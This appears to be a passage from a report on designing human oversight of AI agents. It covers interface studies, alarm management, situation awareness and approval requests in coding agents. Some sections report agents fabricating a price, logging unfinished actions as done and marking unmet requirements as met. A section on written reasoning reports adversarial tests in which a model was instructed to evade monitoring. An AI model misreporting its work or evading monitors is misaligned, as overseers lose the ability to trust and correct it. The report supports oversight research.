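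The conditions use words that set no fixed threshold, such as "sufficient" and "fitting". Sterz and colleagues defend this because overseeing a robot takes different amounts of power and knowledge from overseeing an admissions tool, and they treat effectiveness as a matter of degree. That is reasonable for a definition, but a tester cannot use it until someone specifies how much is enough for the particular job.

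Sterz and colleagues also list factors that tend to help or hinder each condition. The technical features, such as intervention options, explanations and tools that preselect cases for review, support causal power and epistemic access. None of them supports self-control or fitting intentions, which they connect with training, motivation, fatigue and job design. They say the list is incomplete, and it doesn't settle whether a better interface can keep an overseer attentive and willing. Two small studies have looked into this question.

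### Experts who graded instead of overseeing

For *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) ran four workshops with three people in each. Two groups were computer science students and two were psychology researchers, and all 12 participants had graded student work before. In the first two-hour session, they had 20 minutes to oversee an AI system that had graded 41 answers to each of two exercises, which allowed less than 15 seconds per answer. They then discussed what they had done and what they needed. In the second session, also two hours long, each group designed an interface on paper.

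Most participants began by grading every answer themselves and comparing their marks with the AI's. All four groups later said this was inefficient and the goal was unachievable. One psychologist knew she was supposed to oversee the AI but found that the layout of the answers drew her back into her old way of marking exams. Participants felt unsupported, and some felt useless or bored.

After reflecting, the groups came up with better approaches. All of them wanted to concentrate on a subset of answers where they expected the AI to do worse, such as those with zero or full marks. One group looked for students who would fail because the AI had been too strict. A member of that group who set out to prevent unjust failures had a better experience than a colleague who looked for undeserved full marks and felt bad about taking marks away.

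In their paper designs, the groups tried to avoid regrading. Two deliberately left out the button for accepting or rejecting each test and kept only a button for finishing the whole task. One of these two also separated finding errors from fixing them. Other groups added sorting tools, confidence scores and reminders to stop after a certain time.

There is a good argument for leaving out the accept button. In later work, Faas and other colleagues adopt Kevin Baum and Johann Laux's distinction between a person who must act before the system can produce any result and a person who stands outside the process and can correct it. An overseer who has to accept every grade becomes a step in producing the grades and may soon click out of habit. Without the button, though, the log would have to record which tests she opened, so that the university does not mistake an unread test for an approved one.

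Some groups wanted the AI to behave like a colleague, and one drew a penguin that danced or smiled at good answers. Faas et al. warn that such designs may increase bias and over-reliance. This is a serious objection for an overseer, who has to be ready to conclude that the AI is wrong.

The researchers combined the results with SMART, a model from work psychology that describes good work as stimulating, giving people a sense of mastery, allowing autonomy, connecting them with others and making tolerable demands. They derived 12 points for designers to consider, such as how the interface shapes a person's understanding of their role and how it shows the effect of their interventions. The workshops did not test these ideas. Nobody used the paper interfaces to oversee an AI system, and the researchers analyzed what people said and drew rather than how many grading errors they caught.

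### Three months with a learning assistant

In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) put some of these ideas into use. They followed eight tutors on a university statistics course for three months. The tutors' normal job included grading exercises, but they oversaw a chatbot that helped 159 students with exercises and did no grading. Each tutor read at least five anonymised conversations a week and wrote feedback on how the chatbot should have behaved.

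The method was action research, in which researchers study a real job, change something and observe what follows. One researcher attended 12 weekly meetings, and the tutors filled in four questionnaires and took part in two workshops, after six and 12 weeks. At the first workshop, the tutors described the task as repetitive and did not know whether their feedback had any effect. For most of the term the feedback had no effect, because the lecturer wanted to check its quality before using it to change the chatbot. The tutors therefore had almost no causal power, which is one of the four conditions.

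In week nine, the researchers made six changes. They let tutors filter conversations, save them for later, share them with other tutors, receive comments on their feedback and send messages to students. They also used the tutors' feedback to rewrite the chatbot's instructions once, asking for shorter explanations and hints that gave away less.

The filter was the clearest success. Seven of the eight tutors valued being able to choose which conversations to review, although the task still felt repetitive. Sharing created a sense of community and replaced a workaround, since some tutors had already been passing anonymised conversations to each other through private channels. Ratings of mastery rose for seven tutors and stayed the same for one. Yet all but one gave the task the same or a lower rating for connection to other people, possibly because sharing had made them notice what was missing.

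The tutors were unsure whether they made a difference, and a better screen could not remove that doubt. They had seen the chatbot change once, and wanted their comments to affect its behaviour regularly. Some used student messages to intervene more directly, and one used them to send feedback to the AI, although the messages were not meant for that.

The tutors also disagreed about what the chatbot should do. One noticed that he had treated something as a problem in one conversation and its opposite as a problem in another. Faas and colleagues conclude that an interface can display a standard and show where tutors diverge from it, but someone in the organisation has to choose it. The overseer at the refund shop would have the same difficulty if nobody had decided whether a late return counts as a wrong refund.

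The evidence for these results is limited. The tutors used the new interface for only about three weeks, there was no comparison group, and all six changes took effect at the same time, so it is hard to separate their effects. The end of term may also have affected the ratings. The study tracked the quality of the work but did not test whether the tutors found more faults. Faas and colleagues claim only that the findings may transfer to similar tasks.

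The tasks most similar to those in the two studies are slow reviews of large numbers of records, such as the refund overseer's daily sample. Overseers who used to do the job themselves, including in radiology, may well be tempted to redo the work. Neither study is much of a guide to emergencies, because the tutors had a week to read five conversations and grading errors do not usually get worse within minutes.

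### Bainbridge's ironies and the limits of attention

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, described a problem similar to the graders' frustration in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which is mainly about chemical plants and other process industries. She cites an experiment by Ephrath in which computer help made performance worse, because the operators made the decisions anyway and then had to check the computer as well.

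Her argument begins with designers who think people are unreliable and try to remove them. The designers automate what they can, which leaves people with the tasks nobody knew how to automate, including watching the automation and taking over when it fails. Operators usually take over because something is wrong, so they need more skill than average at that moment. But their skills have faded because the machine has been doing the work.

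Bainbridge describes several reasons why a person monitoring a process may struggle to take it over. Experienced operators bring a process to a new level with a few smooth actions, while inexperienced ones overshoot and correct, and an expert who has only been watching may become inexperienced again. People also find it harder to recall knowledge they seldom use. And they need time to work out what the process is currently doing. Manual operators sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to do this, but an overseer who answers a sudden alarm doesn't have that time.

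Bainbridge cites Mackworth's 1950 studies as evidence that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. She concludes that people cannot do the basic job of monitoring for unlikely faults, so automatic alarms must do it. Keeping a written log does not solve the problem, because operators can write down numbers without taking them in. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026), a paper about language models, likewise summarises the human research as finding that people get worse at detecting a signal as it becomes rarer and the watch gets longer.

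Rare faults are a problem at the refund shop even if the overseer never gets tired. Suppose that one refund in 200 is wrong and she checks 40 at random each day. The chance that all 40 are correct is

*0.995⁴⁰ ≈ 0.82*

On about four days out of five, she finds nothing wrong. After a few weeks, she could easily come to expect the next refund to be fine.

Mackworth's half-hour does not apply directly to her job, because the refund records give her plenty to read. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of people working with AI agents, offers more direct evidence. Participants resolved 12 of 24 hidden defects when the defective task came immediately after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. They often remained confident after missing a defect, even when they had seen the outcome of the previous round. An overseer's confidence therefore looks like a poor measure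 of her attention, though the numbers are small and the study describes its evidence as suggestive.

Bainbridge's remedies include a short period of manual control in each shift or, where that is impractical, practice on a simulator. She thinks adding extra failures to the live system would be a mistake because people would stop trusting it. The shop could instead give the overseer copies of old refunds with planted faults and tell her the results afterwards. Sterz and colleagues cite research in which practice with system errors helped people recognise errors later. The overseer will need more of this practice as the agents improve, because she will encounter fewer real faults.

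Bainbridge raises a further difficulty, which practice cannot solve. If an organisation installs a computer because it makes better decisions than people, a person cannot check those decisions one by one in real time and can only judge at a higher level whether they are acceptable. The refund overseer can do that by comparing money paid out with goods returned.

### One interface or two

A shared interface gives operators and overseers common ground, meaning facts that each knows the other can see. If a customer service worker calls to say a refund looks wrong, both should find it under the same number and with the same status. With a time margin of one minute, they don't have time to work out that "released" on one screen means "paid" on the other. Gaube and colleagues add that monitoring suffers when relevant information is scattered across systems. One interface is also cheaper to build,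 test and update.

Using the same people for both roles also preserves their skills. A radiologist who reads scans every day keeps the skills that, by Bainbridge's argument, a full-time overseer would lose. According to Langer, Dachselt and colleagues in *Challenges of Human Oversight*, the EU's AI Act allows the overseer to be either an employee who uses the system for her work or someone from outside.

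The case for separation rests on independence and workload. Sterz and colleagues describe how a judge who sees a high risk score for a defendant tends to notice the facts that agree with it. Making people think about a case before they decide seems to partly reduce this effect, although they like the system less. Another option is to hide the system's output until they have reached their own view. An operator with 80 cases a day cannot work this way, because the output would come too late to save her time, but an overseer can do it on a sample of cases.

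An overseer's workload is hard to predict from a system's accuracy alone. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's cases and 29.6% of the other's. A company that estimates workload from accuracy may therefore give an overseer far more cases than she can handle. Adding her charts and alerts to a busy operator's screen would burden the operator as well.

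None of these studies compared a shared interface with separate ones, so the choice rests on indirect evidence. Most organisations would probably do best with one set of records and two views of it. At the shop, both views would use the same refund numbers, times and status words. The operator's view would open on the next case. The overseer's would open on groups of refunds, and her daily sample would hide the agent's decisions. An overseer who also handles refunds would switch between the views, and a label would show which job she was doing. The overseer would still need one figure from outside the shared records, such as the payment provider's total, because an error in those records would appear in both views.

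Giving one person separate operator and overseer views does not help when the two jobs conflict. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a human resources manager who must invite only the best candidates and also correct unfair rankings. If she can correct the unfairness only by inviting people who look less suitable, she has a reason to overlook it whichever screen she uses. The company then needs a second person with the authority to overrule her.

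## What monitoring displays must show

The refund overseer's view first shows groups of refunds. To decide whether to pause the refunds, she needs to know what the agents are doing, whether it is good for the shop, and how much more they will pay out before she can stop them.

### Three levels of situation awareness

The engineer Mica Endsley similarly divides situation awareness into perception (level 1), comprehension (level 2) and projection (level 3), as quoted in *A Study on Human-Swarm Interaction* (2025).

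Each level requires different information. For the fault in which the agents issue 12 wrong $50 refunds a minute, level 1 requires the current refund rate, the usual rate for that hour and the version of the agents. Level 2 requires the money refunded beside the value of the goods returned, so that the overseer can see that the shop is paying money it doesn't owe. Level 3 requires a projection, such as that the loss will reach the $6,000 limit in six minutes. If the screen shows only dollars per minute, she has to make the comparison and the projection in her head while the loss grows. The screen should also state that the projection assumes a constant rate, because otherwise it can mislead her.

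Researchers use the same levels to test what people know. In one technique, they stop a task, blank the screen and ask questions. *Training Human-Robot Teams by Improving Transparency Through a Virtual Spectator Interface* (2025) reports an experiment of this kind with 66 people and a team of robot vehicles. Participants answered one question per level about each vehicle, five times in each trial. Designers can use such questions to decide what a display must show. If the overseer should know how much the shop will have lost in five minutes, the screen has to give her that figure or an easy way to work it out.

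### The same levels for an automated agent

Jessie Chen and colleagues applied the three levels to the automated agent itself. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (2025) summarises their model, Situation Awareness-based Agent Transparency, as covering the agent's status, reasoning and future plans. For example, a display might show that a refund agent is paying a claim for a broken lamp (status) because damaged goods qualify for a refund without a return (reasoning), and that it plans to pay the next 80 claims under the same exception (future plans).

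An overseer needs both versions of the levels, because knowing why the agent paid does not tell her whether the shop owed the money. The agent's reason for paying may be coherent even if the exception itself is wrong, perhaps because an update widened it by mistake.

The evidence for showing more of an agent's workings is mixed, and most of it comes from robots and vehicles. According to *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming*, transparency improved performance and trust in simulations with two systems, but increased workload and slowed decisions under some conditions. *Transparency in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Interaction* (2021) compared four transparency modes and found no significant difference in the points participants earned. In *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* (2023), an experiment with an AI recommender, participants with more situation awareness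 had to make more effort but were less frustrated and thought they had done better. The literature is also small. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) searched for controlled experiments in safety-critical fields and included 17 in its review.

How much to show also depends on the person. *Designing Intent Communication for Agent-Human Collaboration* (2025) notes that people who know a task well can infer an agent's intent from its actions alone. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025), which is about remotely operated ships, proposes software that selects an overview, a rationale, an estimate of uncertainty or another explanation as workload and risk change. But people may then no longer know where to look. The nuclear guidelines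 by O'Hara and colleagues recommend keeping each function in a consistent place across displays. A reasonable compromise is to fix the position of the essential items and adapt only the explanations.

### The minimum content

The table lists six essential items for the refund overseer's screen, with invented examples. Several of the items come from older machines, and nobody appears to have tested the whole set on an AI system.

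| Item | Example on the overseer's screen | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Current goal and mode | "Paying refunds under $100 without approval" | Chen's model, tested in simulations |
| Actions taken and pending | Refunds paid in the past hour, and the number and value waiting | User studies of software agents, with mixed results |
| Limits of competence | "This version often misreads photos of damaged goods" | Design advice |
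| Uncertainty | Claims most likely to be wrong, with what a person could check | Experiments with confidence scores and with replayed agent runs |
| Data quality | "Warehouse figures are 40 minutes old" | Nuclear guidelines |
| Effect of commands | "Pause sent 10:04:10. Provider confirmed no payments 10:04:50" | Nuclear practice, and an error in a user study of agents |

A monitoring display must describe the system's limits specifically. *Balancing Automation and Human Oversight* (Saghafian, Alsos and colleagues, 2025) cites a framework in which users should be able to ask why a system chose one action over another, when it fails or succeeds, when they can trust it and how they can correct its errors. A permanent notice that the agents can make mistakes answers none of these questions. A list of known faults is better, but it will be out of date just after an update, when the overseer needs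 it most.

Uncertainty is hard to display usefully. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) cites a 2020 experiment in which confidence scores brought people's trust closer to the system's real accuracy but did not improve their decisions. Participants could not tell right answers from wrong ones when the scores were similar.

Even an accurate risk score may not show where a person can help. Suppose two refund claims each have a 30% chance of being wrong. For one, the overseer can open a photo of the parcel and resolve the uncertainty. For the other, she has no more information than the agent had, so reviewing it wastes her time. In *Calibration Is Not Control*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested this distinction by replaying agents' runs up to a certain point and trying different actions from there. On ALFWorld, a set of simulated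 household tasks, replacing a score that predicted failure with one that predicted the benefit of intervening reduced regret, the value lost by not choosing the best action, from 0.51 to 0.09. The gains were small on two reasoning benchmarks, and no human overseers took part. Still, the result supports showing both the risk of an error and what a person could check.

Old data can make a healthy system look faulty or hide a real fault. If the warehouse feed stops, the display shows refunds rising while returned goods stay flat, just as it would if the agents were refunding goods that nobody had sent back. If the payment feed stops, the display doesn't show a real surge in refunds. The nuclear guidelines treat data quality and update rate as parts of display design, and include a section on degraded instruments and interfaces. Every total on the shop's display should show when it was last updated,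 and an outdated total should look different from a current one.

The last item distinguishes the commanded state from the measured state. The valve light at Three Mile Island showed the commanded state, but the crew took it for the measured one. Software agents can cause the same confusion. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes a participant who asked an agent to order food. The participant believed the agent's log, which recorded three items added to the cart, but the browser showed only two.

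An agent's report that it has finished an action should therefore count as a claim until another source confirms it, just as the overseer's screen shows "paused" only after the payment provider confirms the pause. If no confirmation arrives within a minute, the screen should show "not confirmed", because an unchanged screen would leave the overseer unsure whether to keep waiting.

### From many cases to one

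In the same studies, participants wanted an overview from which they could open the details. The refund overseer, for example, should be able to click on an unusual group, see its refunds and open one to view the order, the customer's message and the payment side by side. When she goes back, the same group and dates should still be selected. If she notices one strange refusal, she should also be able to use a single command to find other claims with the same reason, product or agent version.

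An overview can conceal a serious problem in a small group. Suppose the shop receives 5,000 claims a day, 50 of them in Portuguese, and the agents normally refuse 4% of claims in every language. After an update they start to misread Portuguese, and wrongly refuse 15 more of those claims each day:

*normal refusals: 200 ÷ 5,000 = 4.0%*

*after the update: 215 ÷ 5,000 = 4.3%*

The total could easily vary that much by chance. But refusals of Portuguese claims have risen from 2 out of 50 (4%) to 17 out of 50 (34%).

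Random samples are little better. If the overseer checks 40 claims from the whole day, her chance of seeing at least one of the 15 wrong refusals is about

*1 − 0.997⁴⁰ ≈ 11%*

If she takes 10 of her 40 from the Portuguese claims, the chance is about

*1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 97%*

Sampling by group therefore finds the fault much sooner for the same amount of work, but only if someone has thought of language as a possible source of trouble. Dividing claims by every available characteristic would not solve this, because among hundreds of small groups a few will look alarming by chance on any day. The designers could start with groups where errors have occurred before or would do the most harm, and keep part of the sample random to cover groups they missed. The screen should also list the largest payments, since one wrong refund of $5,000 barely changes a daily average.

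### Checking the work of software agents

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies of how people check an agent's work, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The agent worked in Magentic-UI, an interface that displays the agent's plan, a text record of each action, and screenshots.

In one task of the first study, participants asked the agent how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six of them, the agent made up an estimate of the youth price because it could not find the real one, and only three participants noticed. The record of the agent's actions was available throughout, but participants found it long and repetitive.

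The second study compared three summaries: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text with citations, and a "specification" that listed the task's requirements and the assumptions the agent had made. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants judged it correctly 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the citations and 65% with the specification. Participants also took longest with the specification, averaging nearly nine minutes a task. Each design was tested on different tasks, which may explain some of the difference in accuracy. More tellingly, people who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had seemed reasonable.

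The third study compared the ordinary display with a new one that linked the specification to the full record. Participants who recognised a wrong answer did so faster with the new display, in about 230 seconds instead of 271. Overall accuracy was 77% with the new display and 73% with the old one, a difference of 0.18 standard deviations (Hedges' *g*). The confidence interval ran from −0.52 to 0.94, so the new display could plausibly have made accuracy better or worse. When participants missed an error, they were more confident with the new display, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6 (*g* = 0.85).

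As the researchers suggest, the green ticks may be partly to blame. A requirement got a tick whenever the agent had recorded it as met, even if it wasn't. The cart example had the same problem, but the ticks were more persuasive. On an overseer's screen, a tick should mean that something other than the agent has checked the result. Everything else could be labelled "reported by the agent".

*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) studied people as they watched agents use websites with manipulative designs, such as hidden terms. In 14 of 16 tasks, participants were less likely to fall for these designs when supervising the agent. But they concentrated on the path the agent had chosen and were less aware of the rest of the page. They also had to divide their attention between the agent's written plan and its live actions, and 13 said they had to guess the intention behind its choices. An overseer's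 display should show the agent's next intended action beside the place where it will happen, and include relevant options the agent passed over.

### Explanations and over-reliance

Experiments have often found that explanations persuade people without helping them judge. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) summarises controlled studies in which explanations increased people's reliance on AI advice without improving the decisions that people and AI made together. Access to sources may help people spot wrong answers, but citations can also increase trust when the sources barely support the claim.

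Palod and colleagues compared four kinds of explanation in a setting where people could not easily check an AI system's answers themselves. They gave each participant, all high school graduates, eight difficult problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The AI had answered four correctly and four incorrectly. Participants saw the answer alone or with one of the four kinds of explanation, with 25 people in each of the five conditions. They earned a bonus for correctly judging whether the answer was right.

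| What participants saw | Accepted correct answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| The model's written reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of that reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning and one-sided arguments make people accept answers whether they are right or wrong. Their figures support this for one-sided arguments, but written reasoning raised acceptance of correct answers and barely changed acceptance of wrong ones. People accepted wrong answers least often when shown arguments for and against, but they accepted only about seven fewer in a hundred than people shown the answer alone, a small difference for groups of this size.

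Participants were poor judges of whether the explanations helped them. They rated the one-sided argument helpful most often, in 83% of responses. They judged 56% of answers correctly when they rated the written reasoning helpful, and 67% when they rated it unhelpful.

A display can also change how much people trust an AI without significantly changing how much they rely on it. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that linked each claim in an AI-generated answer about research papers to its evidence. The 26 participants trusted the AI less than with an ordinary interface (*d* = 0.44, just under half a standard deviation), but their reliance on it and their confidence did not change significantly. *Trust Me on This* (Łajewska and Balog, 2026) found that showing source passages raised trust more than two other kinds of explanation did, though only for factual or technical questions, and that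 trust did not always follow the quality of the answer.

The refund overseer's daily sample is a sensible place to show explanations. The screen already hides the agent's decision until she has recorded her own. It could then show the strongest evidence on each side, such as a delivery scan that supports the customer and a previous claim for the same item that does not. A tester should count how many wrong refunds she catches with and without this feature, because asking whether she likes it would not show whether it helps her catch errors.

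### Written reasoning as a display

Many language models write their reasoning step by step before they answer. This text looks like a ready-made display for level 2 of Chen's model, and it can be useful. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) showed 50 people reasoning in six formats, with one error planted in some of the examples. With plain step-by-step text, participants found the faulty step 95.5% of the time and raised false alarms on 7.7% of the correct examples. The most popular format began with an explicit plan, but participants using it found only 57.1% of the errors and raised false alarms on 19.2% of the correct examples.

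These problems were short, usually with about four steps, and each planted error was visible in the text as a wrong calculation or a false premise. Real records may be much longer, and participants in *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) found long reasoning overwhelming. They asked for shorter text that highlighted assumptions and turning points. Reasoning can also leave out steps, and in *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) these omissions were the hardest errors to detect. People who missed an error trusted the model nearly as much as if the reasoning had been sound.

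Finding a mistake in the text is also different from finding out why the model reached its answer. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, removed single sentences from the reasoning of two models and had the models rewrite a later sentence. If its meaning changed, the later sentence had depended on the missing one. Eighty people then answered 50 questions that asked them to pick the influential sentence from four candidates. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Even when at least half of them chose the same sentence, that choice was right only about 40% of the time. The problems were simple arithmetic that any participant could have followed. An overseer who reads that an agent paid a refund "because the lamp was broken" may likewise be wrong about what led to the payment.

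Written reasoning may become less informative as models change. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for its model GPT-6 Astra reports that monitorability, roughly how well a monitor can detect misbehaviour from the model's reasoning and actions, had fallen since GPT-5.6 Sol. The finding comes largely from adversarial tests, in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring. Astra was less likely than Sol to violate safety and security restrictions overall, but OpenAI still takes the trend seriously and wants auditing methods that go beyond reading a model's reasoning. Some AI safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they were alarmed by Astra's design. They feared that other companies would extend the technique until people could no longer read a model's reasoning at all, though they did not necessarily think it made Astra itself harder to monitor.

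The shop can still give its overseer the agents' reasoning, one click away from each refund and labelled as the agent's own account. She can use it to form a suspicion, for example that the agents have misunderstood an exception, and then check the order and the payment. Testers should also hide the reasoning and introduce a fault. If she cannot find the fault without the reasoning, the display depends too heavily on text that the next version of the agents may not provide.

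## Alarms and requests for help in abnormal operation

People are poor at watching for rare events, so software has to monitor the refund agents and call the overseer when something goes wrong. The call may be an alarm, which goes off when a measurement crosses a limit, or a request for help from an AI system that has stopped to wait for an answer. Either one interrupts her work, so too many calls can be as dangerous as too few.

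### From deviation to response

At 10:00 a bad update makes the shop's agents start paying refunds for goods that nobody has returned. Software has to detect the change and raise an alarm. The overseer then has to notice the alarm, diagnose the fault, pause the payments and confirm that money has stopped leaving the account. In the shop's design these steps take nine of the ten minutes available, so a one-minute delay at any step uses up the margin.

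Each step can fail. The detector may average refunds over too long a period to pick up a sudden fault. The alarm may appear behind the complaint that the overseer is answering. To prevent this, the 2020 edition of the nuclear guidelines by O'Hara and colleagues recommends a notice on whatever display the person is using, giving the alarm's priority and location. The overseer may see the alarm but wrongly attribute the refunds to a product recall, or may send the pause command without checking that it worked.

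Engineers allow for such failures in their safety calculations. According to HSE's *Control systems*, guidance from the UK's workplace safety regulator, they typically assume that an operator in a well designed system fails to act correctly one time in ten. With a detector that catches 95% of faults, the chance that a fault is both detected and handled correctly is

*0.95 × 0.90 ≈ 86%*

About one fault in seven would get through.

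ONR's *Human Machine Interface (HMI)* (2025), guidance for inspectors at the UK's nuclear regulator, says a signal should be an alarm only if someone can define the response to it. Otherwise, it should be a warning, an alert or a log entry. A warning shows that a reading is approaching its limit, and an alert reports something that needs no action, such as a change of state. At the shop, the start of a new agent version is an alert. HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?* adds that operators need time to respond before the situation gets worse. An alarm that goes off after the money has gone doesn't give them that time.

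The guidelines by O'Hara and colleagues also list what an alarm message should contain. It should name the specific condition and give the source, the time, the priority, the limit and the actual reading. The immediate actions and the written procedure should be there too, or one click away. The shop's alarm could read:

> HIGH PRIORITY, 10:03. Refunds without a return: $600 a minute (3-minute average, limit $100). Source: payment provider and warehouse. Agents updated 09:58. Check the recall list. If there is no recall, pause payments. Procedure R3.

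A message that read only "refund anomaly" would leave her to look up most of this while the loss grew.

### Priorities and alarm rates

The priority of an alarm should depend on how much harm will follow if nobody responds and how soon someone has to act. A payment fault that costs $600 a minute is high priority. A rise in wrongly refused claims may do as much damage over a week, but it can wait until the overseer has dealt with the payment fault. O'Hara and colleagues recommend that people never have to scroll to see a high-priority alarm, and that alarms needing rapid action be distinguished in two ways, such as by colour and position.

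Alarm priorities don't help operators decide what to handle first if most alarms are marked urgent. IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021), from a chemical engineers' safety group, gives a target of roughly 80% low-priority, 15% medium-priority and 5% high-priority alarms. It also collects the limits on alarm rates from the American standard ISA-18.2 (with its international counterpart, IEC 62682) and from EEMUA 191, a guide by an association of industrial equipment users.

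| Measure, for one operator's console | Target | Poor |
|---|---|---|
| Average alarms in ten minutes, steady operation | About 1 | More than 2 |
| Most alarms in any ten minutes | 10 or fewer | More than 20 |
| Share of time in an alarm flood (more than 10 alarms in ten minutes) | Under 1% | More than 2.5% |
| Alarms still active after about a day | Fewer than 5 (ISA) or 10 (EEMUA) | More than 20 |

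The average of one alarm in ten minutes reflects the time an operator typically needs to assess a problem, correct it and see the reading recover. The worst ten minutes matter more than the average, because operators hardly need alarms when a plant is stable. Human Factors 101's *Alarm management* quotes EEMUA 191 as allowing fewer than ten alarms in the first ten minutes after a major upset. The crew at Three Mile Island received about 100 alarms within minutes.

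Operators who get too many alarms learn to ignore them. HPOG's *Alarm handling*, a briefing for the oil and gas industry, describes an Australian gas plant where explosions killed two people in 1998. The control room had 300 to 400 alarms a day, and investigators found that operators routinely ignored them. During another incident there were 8,500 alarms, all within one 12-hour shift according to Human Factors 101. At the target rate, a shift of that length would have 72.

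These limits are benchmarks for large process plants with central control rooms, and the IChemE Safety Centre tells other industries to adjust them. They come from the 2013 edition of EEMUA 191 and the 2016 edition of ISA-18.2. Operations Engineer's *EEMUA releases guidance on industrial alarm systems* (2024) reports a newer edition of EEMUA 191 with material on remote sites. Designers should check that edition before they put a number in a contract. One alarm per ten minutes is a reasonable starting point for an AI overseer, but testers would have to find out how many an overseer can investigate properly.

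### Why most alarms are false

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when real faults are rare. The shop's 5,000 daily claims lead to, say, 10,000 actions by the agents, of which 0.1% are harmful. A detector catches 95% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 2% of the rest:

*harmful actions: 10,000 × 0.1% = 10*

*real alarms: 10 × 95% = 9.5*

*false alarms: 9,990 × 2% ≈ 200*

*share of alarms that are real: 9.5 ÷ 209.5 ≈ 4.5%*

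The overseer sees about 21 false alarms for every real one. Even if the detector caught all ten harmful actions, only 4.8% of alarms would be real. Reducing the false alarm rate from 2% to 0.1% instead would make nearly half of the alarms real.

There are about 70 alarms in each of the three eight-hour shifts, or one every seven minutes, and about three of the 70 are real. If each alarm takes five minutes to investigate, they fill almost six hours. If each comes with enough evidence to judge it in 30 seconds, they take 35 minutes. Each alarm should therefore start with the facts that could settle it, such as the order, the return scan and the payment, along with the rule that the action seems to have broken.

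Grouping alarms saves more time. When a warehouse scanner falls behind, 40 alarms about missing returns may have one harmless cause, and the overseer should be able to deal with them together. But one of those alarms could come from a real theft. O'Hara and colleagues advise against combining alarms that differ in importance, or that need different actions when the person cannot readily see which condition has occurred. They also want people to be able to see the individual alarms, and to get a new signal when another alarm joins a group that someone has already acknowledged.

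Dismissing an alarm should take one command and a reason from a short list. The log should record the alarm, the evidence on the screen, the reason and who dismissed it. The maintainer can then see which rule causes most of the false alarms, and a second person can check a sample of dismissals for real faults. If the overseer silences a whole group, the alarms should come back automatically after a set time, a practice that process plants call shelving.

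Designers can also put a second filter behind the first. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes this arrangement for Claude Code, an AI agent that writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. A fast first stage errs on the side of blocking, and a slower second stage reasons about the actions the first has flagged.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Harmful actions missed |
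|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

If one action in 1,000 were harmful, as at the shop, the second stage would raise the share of alarms that are real from about 1% to 17%, but it would also more than double the number of harmful actions missed. The miss rates are uncertain because Anthropic had only 52 real cases to test. Whichever detector the shop chooses, some harmful actions will raise no alarm, so the overseer still needs her daily sample.

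### Approval requests from software agents

An agent that asks for permission before each command in effect raises an alarm each time, and nearly all of these alarms are false. Claude Code originally asked before running commands or changing files. Anthropic first reported that users accepted 93% of these requests. By August 2026 they accepted 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

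If only one command in 1,000 is harmful, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of them, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. To find out whether people are reading the requests, someone has to plant a harmful one and see whether they reject it.

Anthropic tested whether people would reject dangerous commands, using 1,053 paid testers who worked on code in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one request changed to a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Anthropic's automatic filter blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, and the testers caught only six that it missed. The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

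This is far from the 90% that engineers assume for an operator in a well-designed plant. But the testers had less to lose than people working on their own projects, and Anthropic published the results to explain why it was changing its own product. The comparison also omits how many safe commands the filter would have blocked in the same sessions. The study does show fairly clearly that a stream of routine requests is a weak safeguard when nothing else makes people stop and read.

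Many users had already found ways to avoid the requests. Anthropic reports that 62% had at some point either turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the text instructions that can change almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. Designers who add requests to make an agent safer may therefore find that some users turn them all off.

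Developers have tried several alternatives:

- A sandbox confines the agent to an isolated part of the computer. It gives strong protection, but someone has to configure each new tool, and tasks that need the network break the isolation.
- An allowlist lets the agent carry out named safe actions without asking. It works well for narrow rules such as "format this code", but 43% of active command-line users had written rules so broad that they allowed almost any command.
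- Approval of a plan replaces many small decisions with one larger one. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of individual requests. Some of these rejections are probably about taste rather than safety, but they suggest that people read the plans.
- An automatic filter checks each action and calls a person only when the agent gets stuck.

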